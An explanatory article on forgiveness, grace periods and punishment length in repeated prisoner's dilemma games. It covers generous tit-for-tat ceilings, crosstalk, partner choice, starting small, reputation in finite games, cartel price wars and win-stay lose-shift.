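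Setting q below the ceiling has a drawback, which appears only when players make mistakes. Suppose Ann and Bob both play GTFT with q at 1/3, b is four times c, and Ann defects by accident. If Bob retaliates, he saves c now but loses an average of b(1 − q), or about 2.7c, in the next round, so he would do better to forgive every time. With an error rate of 1 percent, a player who always cooperates earns about 1 percent more against this GTFT player than another GTFT player would. GTFT below the ceiling is therefore not quite a Nash equilibrium once there are errors, because the best reply to it is unconditional cooperation. Above the ceiling, the best reply is constant defection. Only at the ceiling is GTFT a best reply to GTFT, and there every other strategy is a best reply too.

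When a player can gain by switching strategies, the size of the gain matters. Glynatsi and colleagues find that when errors are extremely rare, almost all strategies that sustain cooperation without errors remain approximate equilibria, in which a player who switches can gain only a negligible amount. For higher error rates, they identify a set of equalizers that still sustain cooperation. With one round of memory, the set contains only GTFT. With longer memories, it includes delayed variants, and whether strategies other than equalizers can also sustain cooperation is an open question.

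Equalizers are fragile in a population, too. Wolfe and Plotkin modelled learners who adjust p and q in whatever direction raises their payoff against the others. A population exactly at the ceiling stays there, but moving even one learner away can destabilise it. If the learners become a little more forgiving and all adjust at the same rate, the population never returns. Whether a population would reach the ceiling in the first place is a separate question.

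### Remembering more than one round

A player who remembers more than the last move could be gentler with a partner who has slipped once and harsher with one who keeps defecting, which might let the player forgive more overall. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out the limits of this by looking for partner strategies (fully cooperative equilibria) among strategies that react to the partner's last n moves.

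As with one round of memory, it is enough to test a short list of deviations. The researchers first show that against such a player, the partner gains nothing by tracking anything except their own last n moves. They then show that the partner always has a best reply that involves no randomness. This leaves 16 deviations to test for two rounds of memory and at most 256 for three, and most of these are redundant.

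For two rounds of memory in the donation game, let p_CD be the probability of cooperating when the partner cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round, and define the other three probabilities in the same way. The strategy is a partner strategy if and only if

- p_CC = 1
- (p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b)
- p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b

The two inequalities come from two ways a partner could deviate from steady cooperation. A partner who always defects faces p_DD in every round, which gives the last line by the same reasoning as for GTFT. A partner who alternates faces p_DC when defecting and p_CD when cooperating, and so earns (p_CD + p_DC)b − c over two rounds. That must not exceed the 2(b − c) from steady cooperation. When b is four times c, a player can cooperate with an average probability of up to 0.875 after one defection in the last two rounds, and up to 0.75 after two.

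Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) always cooperates after a single defection, so p_CD and p_DC are both 1. Their average exceeds the limit no matter how little a player gives up to cooperate, so a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting will always profit.

The rule extends to a memory of any length if the player only counts defections. A player who remembers n rounds, k of which contained a defection, may cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b), so each remembered defection must lower the probability by c/(nb). This reduction is small when n is large, but it lasts for n rounds, so one defection still loses the partner an expected c/b acts of cooperation in total. With GTFT, the whole reduction falls in the next round. A longer memory spreads the punishment over more rounds without making it smaller, and the ceiling for a partner who has defected in every remembered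 round remains 1 − c/b.

A strategy that responds to the order of the co-player's last three moves, not just the number of defections, must be tested against five deviations. These are constant defection, alternation, and three other repeating patterns, such as two cooperations followed by a defection. For each pattern, the highest permitted average probability of cooperating falls in proportion to the share of defections. In prisoner's dilemmas other than the donation game, there are more conditions and they lose this simple form.

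Under these conditions only the sum of p_CD and p_DC counts, so it does not matter whether a player punishes at once or a round later. Timing did matter in simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, in which populations of 100 players imitated one another and occasionally tried random strategies, with b twice c. The strategies that resisted the most newcomers kept within the ceilings, but they tended to punish a defection in the last round more heavily than one in the round before. The conditions assume that a strategy always rewards full cooperation, whereas a randomly generated one might do so only 99 percent of the time. Among these imperfect strategies, those that punished at once were harder to displace. Longer memory raised the cooperation rate, although much less among players who only counted how often the other had cooperated.

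### All the reactive equilibria

The ceiling shows how forgiving players can safely be if they want full cooperation. Lesigang and colleagues went further and found every reactive strategy that is a Nash equilibrium against itself, in any game where each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own move and another that depends on their partner's. They group these strategies by the moves two players make when both use the same one. Each of these moves must earn a partner who repeats it forever the same payoff, and no other move may earn more.

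With the two moves of the donation game there are three possible sets, and the conditions for each fit on a line:

- Only cooperation: p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b.
- Only defection: q = 0 and p ≤ c/b.
- Both moves: p − q = c/b, which makes the player an equalizer.

Without errors, GTFT with forgiveness at or below the ceiling is the only kind of reactive strategy that supports full cooperation. A player who never forgives and rewards cooperation with probability below c/b gives the partner no reason to cooperate, even if that player sometimes cooperates.

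The method is useful when players have more than two moves. Lesigang and colleagues add a third move, moderation, which costs less than full cooperation and gives the partner less. Suppose full cooperation costs 1 and gives 3, while moderation costs 0.5 and gives 2. To sustain full cooperation, a player can return an average benefit of at most 2.5 after the partner moderates and at most 2 after the partner defects. After a defection, the player could therefore cooperate fully two times out of three, as the earlier ceiling allows, or moderate every time. Both give an average of 2, but moderating every time doesn't rely on chance. After the partner moderates, the player can forgive more, for example by cooperating fully half the time and moderating the other half.

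The third move can also be a punishment, which lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the partner. The conditions for cooperation then become less strict. If punishing takes 3 points from the partner, a player who punishes instead of defecting can forgive five out of six defections rather than two out of three, because each punishment harms the partner more than a defection would.

In simulations of imitation in a population of 100, with moderation as the third move, the equilibria that lasted were those in which players settle on a single move. Players settled on moderation when full cooperation brought only a little more benefit than moderation, and on full cooperation when it brought a lot more. Equalizers were rare. Lesigang and colleagues also generated 100 random equilibria of each kind and exposed each to 100,000 random newcomers, which invaded the equalizers more often than any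 other kind.

### Several partners at once

So far Ann has dealt only with Bob. In practice people have many relationships at once, and how one person treats them can affect how they treat someone else. They may deliberately pass on a kindness or a slight, or mix up who did what. Reiter and colleagues call this crosstalk. In their model, each player keeps a separate record for every partner, but with probability γ consults the previous partner's record instead of the current partner's.

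For TFT players, any amount of crosstalk eventually destroys cooperation if the group contains one constant defector. Someone whom the defector has just exploited may defect against an innocent neighbour, who retaliates and may in turn defect against someone else. An ordinary execution error, by contrast, damages only the relationship in which it happens. In one simulation with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, a five-by-five grid with a defector in the middle and 24 TFT players eventually lost all cooperation. When the 24 players used GTFT with q = 1/3 instead, only those near the defector earned noticeably less.

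A group's tolerance for crosstalk depends on who meets whom. With fifteen GTFT players at q = 1/3 and one defector, the GTFT players earned more on average than the defector up to γ = 0.85 when the sixteen stood in a circle and met only their two neighbours, but only up to γ = 0.41 when everyone met everyone else. A player with two neighbours will often meet the same one twice in a row, and the record that crosstalk makes the player use is then the correct one.

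The study's title says that crosstalk "requires stronger levels of forgiveness", but crosstalk also lowers the amount of forgiveness players can show without falling behind a defector. Reiter and colleagues calculate the highest q at which the generous players still keep up with the defector. Without crosstalk, this limit is about 0.61 in a group of sixteen, a little below the two-player limit of 2/3 because the group is small. The limit falls steadily as crosstalk increases, and it falls faster in groups where people have more partners.

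As crosstalk becomes more frequent, the most robust q, the one that gives the generous players their largest advantage over the defector, first rises and then falls. Without crosstalk it is zero, since strict retaliation gives a constant defector the least. With a little crosstalk, some forgiveness is worth what it gives the defector because it stops defection from spreading through the group. Once crosstalk is frequent, defection spreads anyway, so the generous players do better to limit what the defector can take from them.

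In a group that contains only forgiving players, crosstalk does speed up the return to full cooperation after a single accidental defection. Players update their records more often, and each update is another chance to forgive. Recovery takes longer when players have more partners.

When everyone meets everyone under crosstalk, the same three kinds of reactive strategy withstand every rare newcomer as in the two-player game: conditional cooperators who forgive less than the limit, players who mostly defect, and equalizers. But crosstalk makes it harder for conditional cooperators to establish themselves. Reiter and colleagues let groups of sixteen learn by imitation, with b ten times c and γ at 0.5. Forgiving strategies took hold in a circle and on a grid, but not where everyone met everyone else, even though the two-player limit at that ratio would allow a player to forgive nine defections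 out of ten.

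## Can a grace period survive players who exploit it?

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) resists exploitation when its forgiveness rate is below the ceiling, because the partner never knows which defections will go unpunished. A grace period removes that uncertainty. If Ann lets Bob know that she won't punish his first two defections, a self-interested Bob will defect twice.

### What a known allowance costs

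Suppose Ann overlooks two defections and defects in every round after a third. Each free defection saves Bob c and changes nothing else, so he uses both. He uses them in the first two rounds because the match might end before he gets another chance. With the payoffs and continuation probability of the Harvard experiment (b = 8, c = 2, δ = 7/8), he expects 51.75 points from the match instead of the 48 he would get by cooperating throughout. Ann expects 33. If Bob also overlooks two defections, both players defect in the first two rounds and each expects 36.75, so the grace period only delays cooperation by two rounds.

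Ann loses more points with a longer allowance. If she overlooks k defections, Bob gains 16(1 − δᵏ) points and she loses four times as much. If k is 11 or more, her expected score for the match is negative, and she would do better never to cooperate.

Still, an allowance that runs out limits the damage. In an endless game where players care about their average payoff, a fixed number of lost rounds makes no difference. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) is easier to exploit, because each time Bob cooperates he can defect again without being punished. If he alternates, he receives b in one round and b − c in the next, an average of b − c/2 instead of the b − c he would get by always cooperating. Ann averages b/2 − c. In the Harvard version, Bob gets 7 points a round and Ann gets 2.

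Raising b does not help Ann, because Bob gains c/2 per round whatever b is. More patience makes things worse for her. If she retaliates only after n defections in a row, Bob can cooperate every nth round and average b − c/n, while she averages b/n − c, which is a loss when n is greater than b/c.

Accidents hurt Bob's scheme, since a slip in one of his cooperative rounds produces three defections in a row, but not enough to defeat it. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that an alternating player invades a TF2T population in every one of their payoff treatments, even when one move in eight goes wrong. If Bob defects once and means to cooperate next, Ann will punish him only if he slips, which happens one time in eight, and the punishment lasts a single round. Defecting saves him c and loses him an expected 0.07b, so he gains by it unless b is at least about fourteen times c.

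TF2T would not be an equilibrium even at a ratio above fourteen, because the best reply to it would then be to always cooperate. Always cooperating is also the best reply to GTFT below the ceiling.

The gain from exploitation also depends on the other players' strategies, because opening with a defection takes advantage of lenient partners but provokes strict ones. Given the mix of strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues estimated for their participants, the best rule that opened with a defection would have outscored the best cooperative rule by about 5 percent when b was twice c, but by only 0.2 percent when b was four times c.

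### Second chances in a noisy game

Lenient Grim (Grim2) defects forever, but only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without errors, it has the same flaw as a grace period. A player facing it can defect in the first round and cooperate in the second, gaining c without affecting later play. So Grim2 is not an equilibrium.

Errors change this, and it takes only a little algebra to see why. Suppose both players use Grim2, and let V₀ be the points a player can expect from the rest of the match after a clean round. Let V₁ be the same figure after a round with one or more defections, and X the figure after cooperation has broken down for good. The chance that neither player slips in a round is s = (1 − ε)². A bad round leaves the pair worse off only if the next one is bad too, so

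V₀ − V₁ = δ(1 − s)(V₁ − X)

If nobody ever slips, s is 1 and the difference is zero, so a player loses nothing by defecting the first time. If slips happen, a player who has used up the second chance may lose the whole relationship through an accident in the next round.

A player who defects after a clean round saves c. The defection spoils the round unless the partner's slip would have spoiled it anyway, so cooperating is worthwhile when

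**c ≤ δ(1 − ε)(V₀ − V₁)**

The table works this out for b = 8, c = 2 and δ = 7/8. Defecting always saves 2 points.

| Error rate | Chance that a round goes wrong by accident | Expected loss from one defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 0.7 points |
| 1 in 16 | 12 percent | 3.1 points |
| 1 in 8 | 23 percent | 3.7 points |
| 30 percent | 51 percent | 1.7 points |

The loss exceeds 2 points only when the error rate is between 0.0332 and 0.2778. Fudenberg and colleagues report these limits, and the condition above gives the same two numbers. Below the lower limit, accidents are so rare that a player can waste the second chance with little risk. Above the upper limit, accidents are so common that cooperation will soon break down whatever the player does, so the player has little future cooperation to lose.

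The range widens as b rises relative to c, since players have more to lose. At the Harvard error rate, b must be at least about 2.6 times c, so Grim2 passes the test in the treatment where the ratio is 4 and fails in the other three.

Grim2 can safely be lenient because its players never stop punishing once they start, whereas a TF2T player punishes for only one round. This combination of leniency and severity has some merit when mistakes are frequent. If one move in eight goes wrong, two Grim2 players who mean to cooperate get about 22 rounds on average before two consecutive rounds contain a mistake, compared with about four rounds under strict Grim. Those 22 rounds are well beyond the length of an average match.

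Noise does not guarantee that people use the second chance as intended, however. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that a version of Grim2 that opens with a defection is an equilibrium at the same payoffs and error rate. When two players both use it, they defect in round 1 and then cooperate, which recreates the mutual grace period for one round.

### Pardons that nobody can count on

TF2T can be exploited because it always forgives a lone defection, not because it delays punishment. In the delayed forms of GTFT that Glynatsi and colleagues studied, Ann never retaliates at once either. But if she forgives exactly as often as the ceiling allows, Bob averages 6 points a round with the Harvard payoffs by alternating between cooperation and defection, the same as if he always cooperated. Against TF2T, he would average 7.

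The same idea works for permanent punishments. Suppose that each time Bob defects, Ann ends cooperation permanently with probability r. A defection saves Bob 2 points but risks the 42 he expects from later rounds, so defecting is not worthwhile if r is above 1/21. At r = 1/21, Ann would pardon twenty defections on average before ending cooperation, yet Bob has no reason to defect even once. He would defect twice, however, if he knew that she would pardon exactly two defections.

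This calculation assumes that Bob knows the odds. If he has to learn them by trying, a small r is a poor deterrent. If he defects ten times, there is about a 61 percent chance that Ann never breaks off, and he might reasonably conclude that she never will. So a player who punishes at random has to do so often enough for partners to notice, or tell them the odds and be believed.

### When players can leave

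So far Ann and Bob have been able to play only with each other. If they can leave and find new partners, each loses most of the power to punish the other. *Repeated games with partner choice*, by Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), starts from this problem.

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) models this kind of exploitation. In each round, players without a partner meet at random, and nobody knows how a new partner behaved before. Each pair plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma, after which either player may end the partnership. If everyone cooperated with new partners from the start, a player could defect, leave, and do the same to the next person, earning b every time. Therefore, no equilibrium exists in which everybody cooperates from the first round.

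One solution is for every pair to begin with some rounds of mutual defection. With the Harvard payoffs and a 7/8 probability that each player remains in the population from one round to the next, one such round is enough. A player who cheats a cooperative partner and leaves gains 2 points immediately but must then go through another round of mutual defection with a new partner. Everyone averages about 4.6 points a round. The same opening round would achieve nothing as a mutual grace period between two people who cannot separate, but here it makes starting again less rewarding.

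That solution requires the whole population to agree on how long to wait. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2016), in *Diverse Behavior Patterns in a Symmetric Society with Voluntary Partnerships*, consider this unlikely in a large and anonymous society, so they start from an equilibrium with two kinds of player. Cooperators cooperate, then stay only if both players cooperated, while myopic defectors defect and leave. With the same numbers as before, the two kinds earn the same when α, the share of cooperators among players looking for a partner, is about 0.63, and everyone averages about 5 points a round. The defectors deter cooperators from cheating, because anyone who leaves a good partnership risks meeting a series of defectors.

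Nobody in this equilibrium tolerates a defection. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara then ask what happens when a pair is about to split up. Suppose Bob has just defected against Ann. If she leaves, her next partner will be a cooperator with probability 0.63. She does exactly as well by staying if 63 percent of the people who defect in the first round and then stay go on to cooperate in the second. Bob likewise gains nothing by leaving if 63 percent of those who stay after a partner's defection cooperate again and the rest defect, so both may as well stay for another round.

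In that equilibrium, some players tolerate a first-round defection because they hope for a long partnership, and others because they plan to defect themselves. The same reasoning can be repeated at the end of the second and later rounds, so tolerance can last for any finite number of rounds. A partner cannot exploit it, because staying with a tolerant partner is worth no more than meeting a stranger. For the same reason, tolerance brings the tolerant player no advantage. All these equilibria give the same average payoff as the one without tolerance.

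The result depends on the proportions being right. If fewer first-round defectors cooperated in the second round than the population at large would lead one to expect, Ann should leave. According to KAKEN's *2022 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, an experiment in Japan found all the strategies of the one-round tolerant equilibria in significant numbers, but not in the proportions that equilibrium requires. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's proof that the tolerant equilibria are stable covers only newcomers whose strategies are sufficiently random. Newcomers who stay and cooperate when the residents would part do well with one another, unless there are also some exploiters among the newcomers.

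Rob and Yang (2006), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, use a similar set-up but study equilibria with the opposite policy, which they call zero tolerance, where a player leaves as soon as the partner defects. Their population contains some people who always cooperate, some who always defect, and some opportunists who do whatever pays. When the opportunists cooperate, only the constant defectors defect, so a single defection proves that the partner will never cooperate, and a second chance would waste a round. In the tolerant equilibria, a player who has just defected is as good a prospect as a stranger. Whether to overlook a first defection therefore depends on what the player can infer from it.

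Zero tolerance deters cheating only if losing a partner hurts. Rob and Yang find that the opportunists cooperate only if the share of constant defectors lies in an intermediate range. If there are too few, someone who cheats and loses a partner soon finds another good one. If there are too many, finding a good partner takes so long that cooperating with strangers isn't worthwhile. Suppose partnerships survive each round with probability 7/8 and players discount the future by the same factor. With the Harvard payoffs, their equations then imply that constant defectors must make up between 37 and 88 percent of the people looking for a partner. That is between about 10 and 80 percent of the whole population, since most cooperators are already paired off.

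The lower limit matches the 37 percent of myopic defectors in the two-strategy equilibrium above. At that point a player does equally well by cooperating or defecting with a new partner. Rob and Yang show that when a population has too few bad types, some opportunists can make up the shortfall by defecting.

Neither model allows for mistakes. If players sometimes defected by accident, zero tolerance would break up good partnerships as well as bad ones, and players would have to weigh the chance that a defection was accidental against what they would lose by searching again. In practice, the option to leave doesn't seem to harm cooperation much. In the experiment reported in *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), letting participants choose partners by mutual consent greatly increased cooperation and allowed them to form long partnerships.

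### Starting small

A new borrower may get only a small loan, or pay a higher interest rate, until a record of repayment earns better terms. Rob and Yang mention this practice as an example of relationships that improve with time. It limits how much the lender loses from early defections, whereas a grace period overlooks them.

Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models such a partnership. Neither partner knows whether the other is the kind of player who would cooperate in the long run. They jointly set the stakes and decide in each round whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, and the two kinds of player separate quickly. Two partners of the cooperative kind can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

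An example in the donation game shows why pessimism matters less. Suppose some players are cheats who hardly care about the future, with a δ of 1/8, while the others have the usual 7/8. Any defection ends the partnership. With full stakes from the first round, Ann loses 2 points if she cooperates with a cheat. With a good partner, cooperating is worth 48 points and defecting is worth 8. She should therefore cooperate if at least 1 in 21 potential partners is good.

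If the stakes instead start at one eighth and double each round until they reach the full amount in round 4, Ann risks only a quarter of a point. Cooperation with a good partner is worth a little less than before, about 36.5 points, but the attempt is justified if just one partner in 143 is good. The slow start is a disadvantage if most partners are good, because two good partners each lose more than 11 points. Starting small therefore suits people who strongly doubt each other.

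The stakes must not rise too fast. A cheat who waits a round gives up 2 points per unit of the current stakes and stands to gain 8 points per unit of the next round's stakes, weighted by 1/8. If the stakes more than double, a cheat facing a good partner does better to cooperate now and betray later. If they rise more slowly, cheats betray in the first round and so reveal themselves. The same argument appears without the math in Grantome's summary of a National Science Foundation award, along with the observation that countries rarely make huge agreements on arms reductions or troop withdrawals quickly.

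In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson apply the principle to a two-round game. They assume that some people will cooperate if their opponent is likely enough to cooperate too. The stakes should then be larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger". Their experiment compared pairs who were told how the stakes would be divided between the rounds with pairs who chose the division themselves.

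A grace period and a small start both make the early rounds a trial, but Ann learns who she is dealing with only from a small start. In a grace period, early defections go unpunished, so good partners and cheats alike have reason to defect. With a small start, a defection ends the relationship, so only a cheat will defect. Starting small requires stakes that the players can vary, which the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't have.

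### A reputation built to be spent

All these arrangements assume that a cheat will defect early. A player who knows when the relationship will end may do better to cooperate until just before then and defect.

If both players are known to be self-interested and the number of rounds is fixed, cooperation should unravel from the last round back to the first. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that building a reputation in such a game is pointless because it will be worthless in the final round. Mutual defection in every round is the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium.

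People in experiments commonly cooperate for a while in games of this kind. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains how self-interested players could do so. A small doubt about the other player is enough. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability θ that Ann can play only tit-for-tat (TFT), and that otherwise she is as self-interested as he is.

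With the Harvard payoffs and θ of at least 1/4, a game of ten rounds goes as follows if Ann is in fact self-interested:

- In round 10 both defect, since there is nothing left to protect.
- In round 9 Bob cooperates. It costs him 2 points, but if Ann is a TFT player he will get 8 in round 10, so he expects to gain 8θ. Ann defects, because Bob is going to defect in round 10 whatever she does.
- In round 8 Ann cooperates. If she defected she would save 2 points, but Bob would know that she was not a TFT player and would defect in round 9, which would cost her 8.
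- In rounds 1 to 7 both cooperate for the same reasons, and Bob has learned nothing about Ann because a real TFT player would have made the same moves.

Ann ends up with 56 points and Bob with 46. If Bob had been sure from the start that she was self-interested, both would have got nothing, so he is far better off for having trusted her, even though he loses out in round 9. Ann exploits her good record in that round, the last in which it has any value, and gets 8 points.

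When θ is smaller, play near the end becomes complicated. Kreps and colleagues do not work it out in full, but they prove that it cannot last long. Once Ann departs from TFT, Bob knows she was only imitating it and both defect from then on, so a surprise defection earns her at most a single payoff of b. Bob can secure about θ(b − c) for each remaining round by cooperating until she defects, so in equilibrium he earns at least about that much. If Ann keeps imitating TFT, she earns almost as much as Bob. With enough rounds left, imitation is therefore worth more to her than a surprise defection.

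In the Harvard version, this argument shows that Ann imitates TFT as long as more than 4/θ + 2 rounds remain. If Bob thinks there is one chance in ten that she is a TFT player, she imitates TFT while more than 42 rounds remain. The bound doesn't depend on the game's length, so in a very long game defection takes up only a tiny share of the rounds. The bound is also loose. At θ = 1/4 it allows for defection in the last 18 rounds, while in the example Ann defects only in the last two.

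Cooperation is possible even when Bob knows that Ann is self-interested. In a case that Kreps and colleagues consider, she isn't sure that he knows, so she keeps imitating TFT in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from it too. Cooperation fails from the outset only if Ann's self-interest is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

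The kind of doubt matters. Kreps and colleagues also consider a version in which each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. If only one player has this suspicion, and it is common knowledge that the suspicious player does not enjoy mutual cooperation, both defect throughout. Suspecting that the other player might play TFT supports cooperation better, because a TFT player keeps cooperating only if the other player does.

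A lenient player cannot use a clean record to tell a TFT player from an imitator until the imitator defects. If Bob grants a partner more latitude the longer they have behaved well, he gives the most to someone who may be about to exploit it. In simulations reported in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) found that partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but that players who exploited it just before the end ultimately drove it out of the population.

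The experimental evidence for the reputation model is mixed. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of how people play. Cox, Jones, Pflum and Healy (2015) ran a sharper test in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their game, one player moves first in each round and the other responds, so the first mover has to guess whether the other is a TFT player. They showed first movers how their current partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. Because second movers could no longer hide how they tended to play, they should have had little to gain from building a reputation.

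Cooperation went up. First movers trusted partners with cooperative histories more, but they did not trust partners with bad histories any less. This is hard to reconcile with the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which solid evidence of self-interest ends cooperation immediately. Some first movers were apparently willing to give known defectors a fresh start, even in a game with a fixed last round.

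## How should cooperation restart after a breach?

Players who punish defection need a way to stop, or one accidental defection will end cooperation for the rest of the match, as it does between two Grim players. Two generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) players retaliate until one of them randomly forgives a defection. Other rules fix the length of the punishment in advance or rely on the player at fault to make amends.

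### How long should a punishment last?

Suppose that after any defection both players defect for m rounds and then cooperate again, whatever either of them did in the meantime. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, calls this limited retaliation. If nobody makes mistakes, a player who defects once gains c and then loses b − c in each of the next m rounds. Defecting does not pay as long as

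**c ≤ (b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ)**

Neither player gains by abandoning the punishment early, since the other will defect for all m rounds regardless.

Each extra round of punishment adds less deterrence than the one before, because the game is less likely to last that long. As m grows, the condition approaches δ ≥ c/b, the threshold for Grim. In Slantchev's example, b is twice c. One round of punishment is then never enough, because the defector loses only as much as they gained, and the game may end before they lose it. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and longer punishments lower the threshold towards 1/2.

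Mistakes weaken the deterrent. A slip by either player may start a punishment even if both mean to cooperate, so a would-be defector has less to lose. Let D stand for the sum δ + … + δᵐ, and let e be the chance that at least one player slips in a given round, which is 1 − (1 − ε)². The condition becomes

**c ≤ (b − c) × (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)D / (1 + eD)**

The table gives the shortest punishment that deters defection when δ is 7/8, as in the Harvard experiment.

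| b/c | No errors | One move in eight goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 round | 1 round |
| 2.5 | 1 round | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 1.5 | 3 rounds | None is long enough |

If players never made errors, the length of the punishment wouldn't affect their scores, because they would never have to carry it out. With errors, every extra round of punishment lowers both players' scores. When b = 8, c = 2 and one move in eight goes wrong, two players in a long game average 4.4 points a round if they punish for one round, 3.4 if they punish for three and 2.1 if they punish for ten. At an error rate of 1 percent, the averages are 5.8, 5.6 and 5.0. The best punishment is therefore the shortest one that still deters. When b is only twice c and one move in eight goes wrong, even the shortest one lasts four rounds, and the players would spend nearly half their time punishing accidents.

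The same trade-off appears in revision games, where players prepare their moves before a deadline and get occasional chances to change them. The usual strategy punishes a single deviation until the deadline. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares this strategy with limited retaliation when players sometimes act by mistake, and concludes that forgiveness is crucial to earning high payoffs.

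If the players know which round is the last, a punishment can also be too long. In *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026) let players forgive a first deviation after a fixed punishment but punish a second one until the end of the game. The fixed punishment must be long enough that the deviator gains nothing overall from deviating. It must also be short enough to leave the rounds needed for the betrayed player to prefer resuming cooperation to defecting as soon as the punishment ends.

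For example, in a ten-round game with b = 8, c = 2 and no discounting, a defection in round 4 should be followed by one to four rounds of punishment. After a first defection in round 8 or later, no length satisfies both rules, and the players defect until the end. The minimum length depends on how tempted and impatient the defector is, so the same offence may require a longer punishment for one player than for the other. These strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, since a player can still gain a little by defecting in the last round.

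Limited retaliation works only if both players know when the punishment started. Suppose Bob misreads Ann's cooperation in round 5 as a defection. He starts punishing in round 6, and Ann, who sees an unprovoked defection, starts in round 7. When Bob returns to cooperation, Ann still has one round of punishment left, which he takes for a new offence. From then on, each player cooperates once every m + 1 rounds, where m is the length of the punishment, and they never cooperate in the same round. With m = 1 this is the feud between two tit-for-tat (TFT) players, and a longer punishment makes it worse.

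### Price wars that nobody provoked

Firms in a cartel can avoid this confusion if they all react to the same public signal. Each firm limits its output to keep the price high but is tempted to sell more than its share. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak.

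The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they start a price war, in which each firm produces what it would without a cartel for a fixed number of periods before returning to restricted output. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but raises the risk of a price war. In equilibrium, these two effects balance at the restricted output, so no firm ever cheats. Price wars still happen because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger.

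Every firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price, yet they still fight a price war. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, each could overproduce without risk, and none would have a reason to restrict output. Once a price war is under way, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

According to earlier work by Porter that the two economists cite, firms earn the most overall when they restrict output less than a monopolist would. They give up some profit in normal periods, which allows them to make these wars shorter and rarer.

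In a numerical example, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Normal periods then last 40 weeks on average, so the cartel has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s.

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars are part of how a successful cartel works. Economists had usually read a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel was breaking down, and some had concluded that the authorities did not need to intervene.

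Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the idea on weekly data from 1880 to 1886 for the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in cost and demand alone explained the movements in price and quantity. This is good evidence that the cartel alternated between collusion and competition, but it does not show what set off the price wars, and real cheating could produce a similar pattern.

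Later work on the same cartel looked at what caused its breakdowns. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, considered whether firms had secretly cut prices and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on commodity markets and rival transport rates and found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets, not demand cycles, triggered the breakdowns. That fits a model in which firms react to bad news they could not have foreseen.

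### Win-stay, lose-shift

Two players who both use win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) can end a punishment without counting rounds. Each cooperates if both made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Suppose Ann defects by mistake in round 5. The two moves differ, so both players defect in round 6. Those moves match, so both cooperate again in round 7.

Recovery takes one round longer after a perception error. If Bob misreads Ann's cooperation in round 5, he defects in round 6 while she cooperates. Both then defect in round 7 and cooperate in round 8. They can recover without agreeing on who was at fault because each only needs to notice that their moves in the previous round differed.

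Between two WSLS players, a deliberate defection has the same consequence as under limited retaliation with m = 1, so deterrence requires the same condition, c ≤ δ(b − c). When δ = 7/8, b must be at least about 2.14 times c. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the condition is T + δP ≤ R + δR. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 points and loses 2 points a round later. Because the later loss is discounted, one round of punishment is never quite enough to deter defection.

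WSLS differs from limited retaliation when the partner does not follow the same rule. A WSLS player cooperates after any round of mutual defection, so against a constant defector it cooperates every other round. With b = 8 and c = 2, the WSLS player loses an average of 1 point a round, the same as a GTFT player with q = 1/2, and the defector gains an average of 4. A TFT player would lose points only in the first round.

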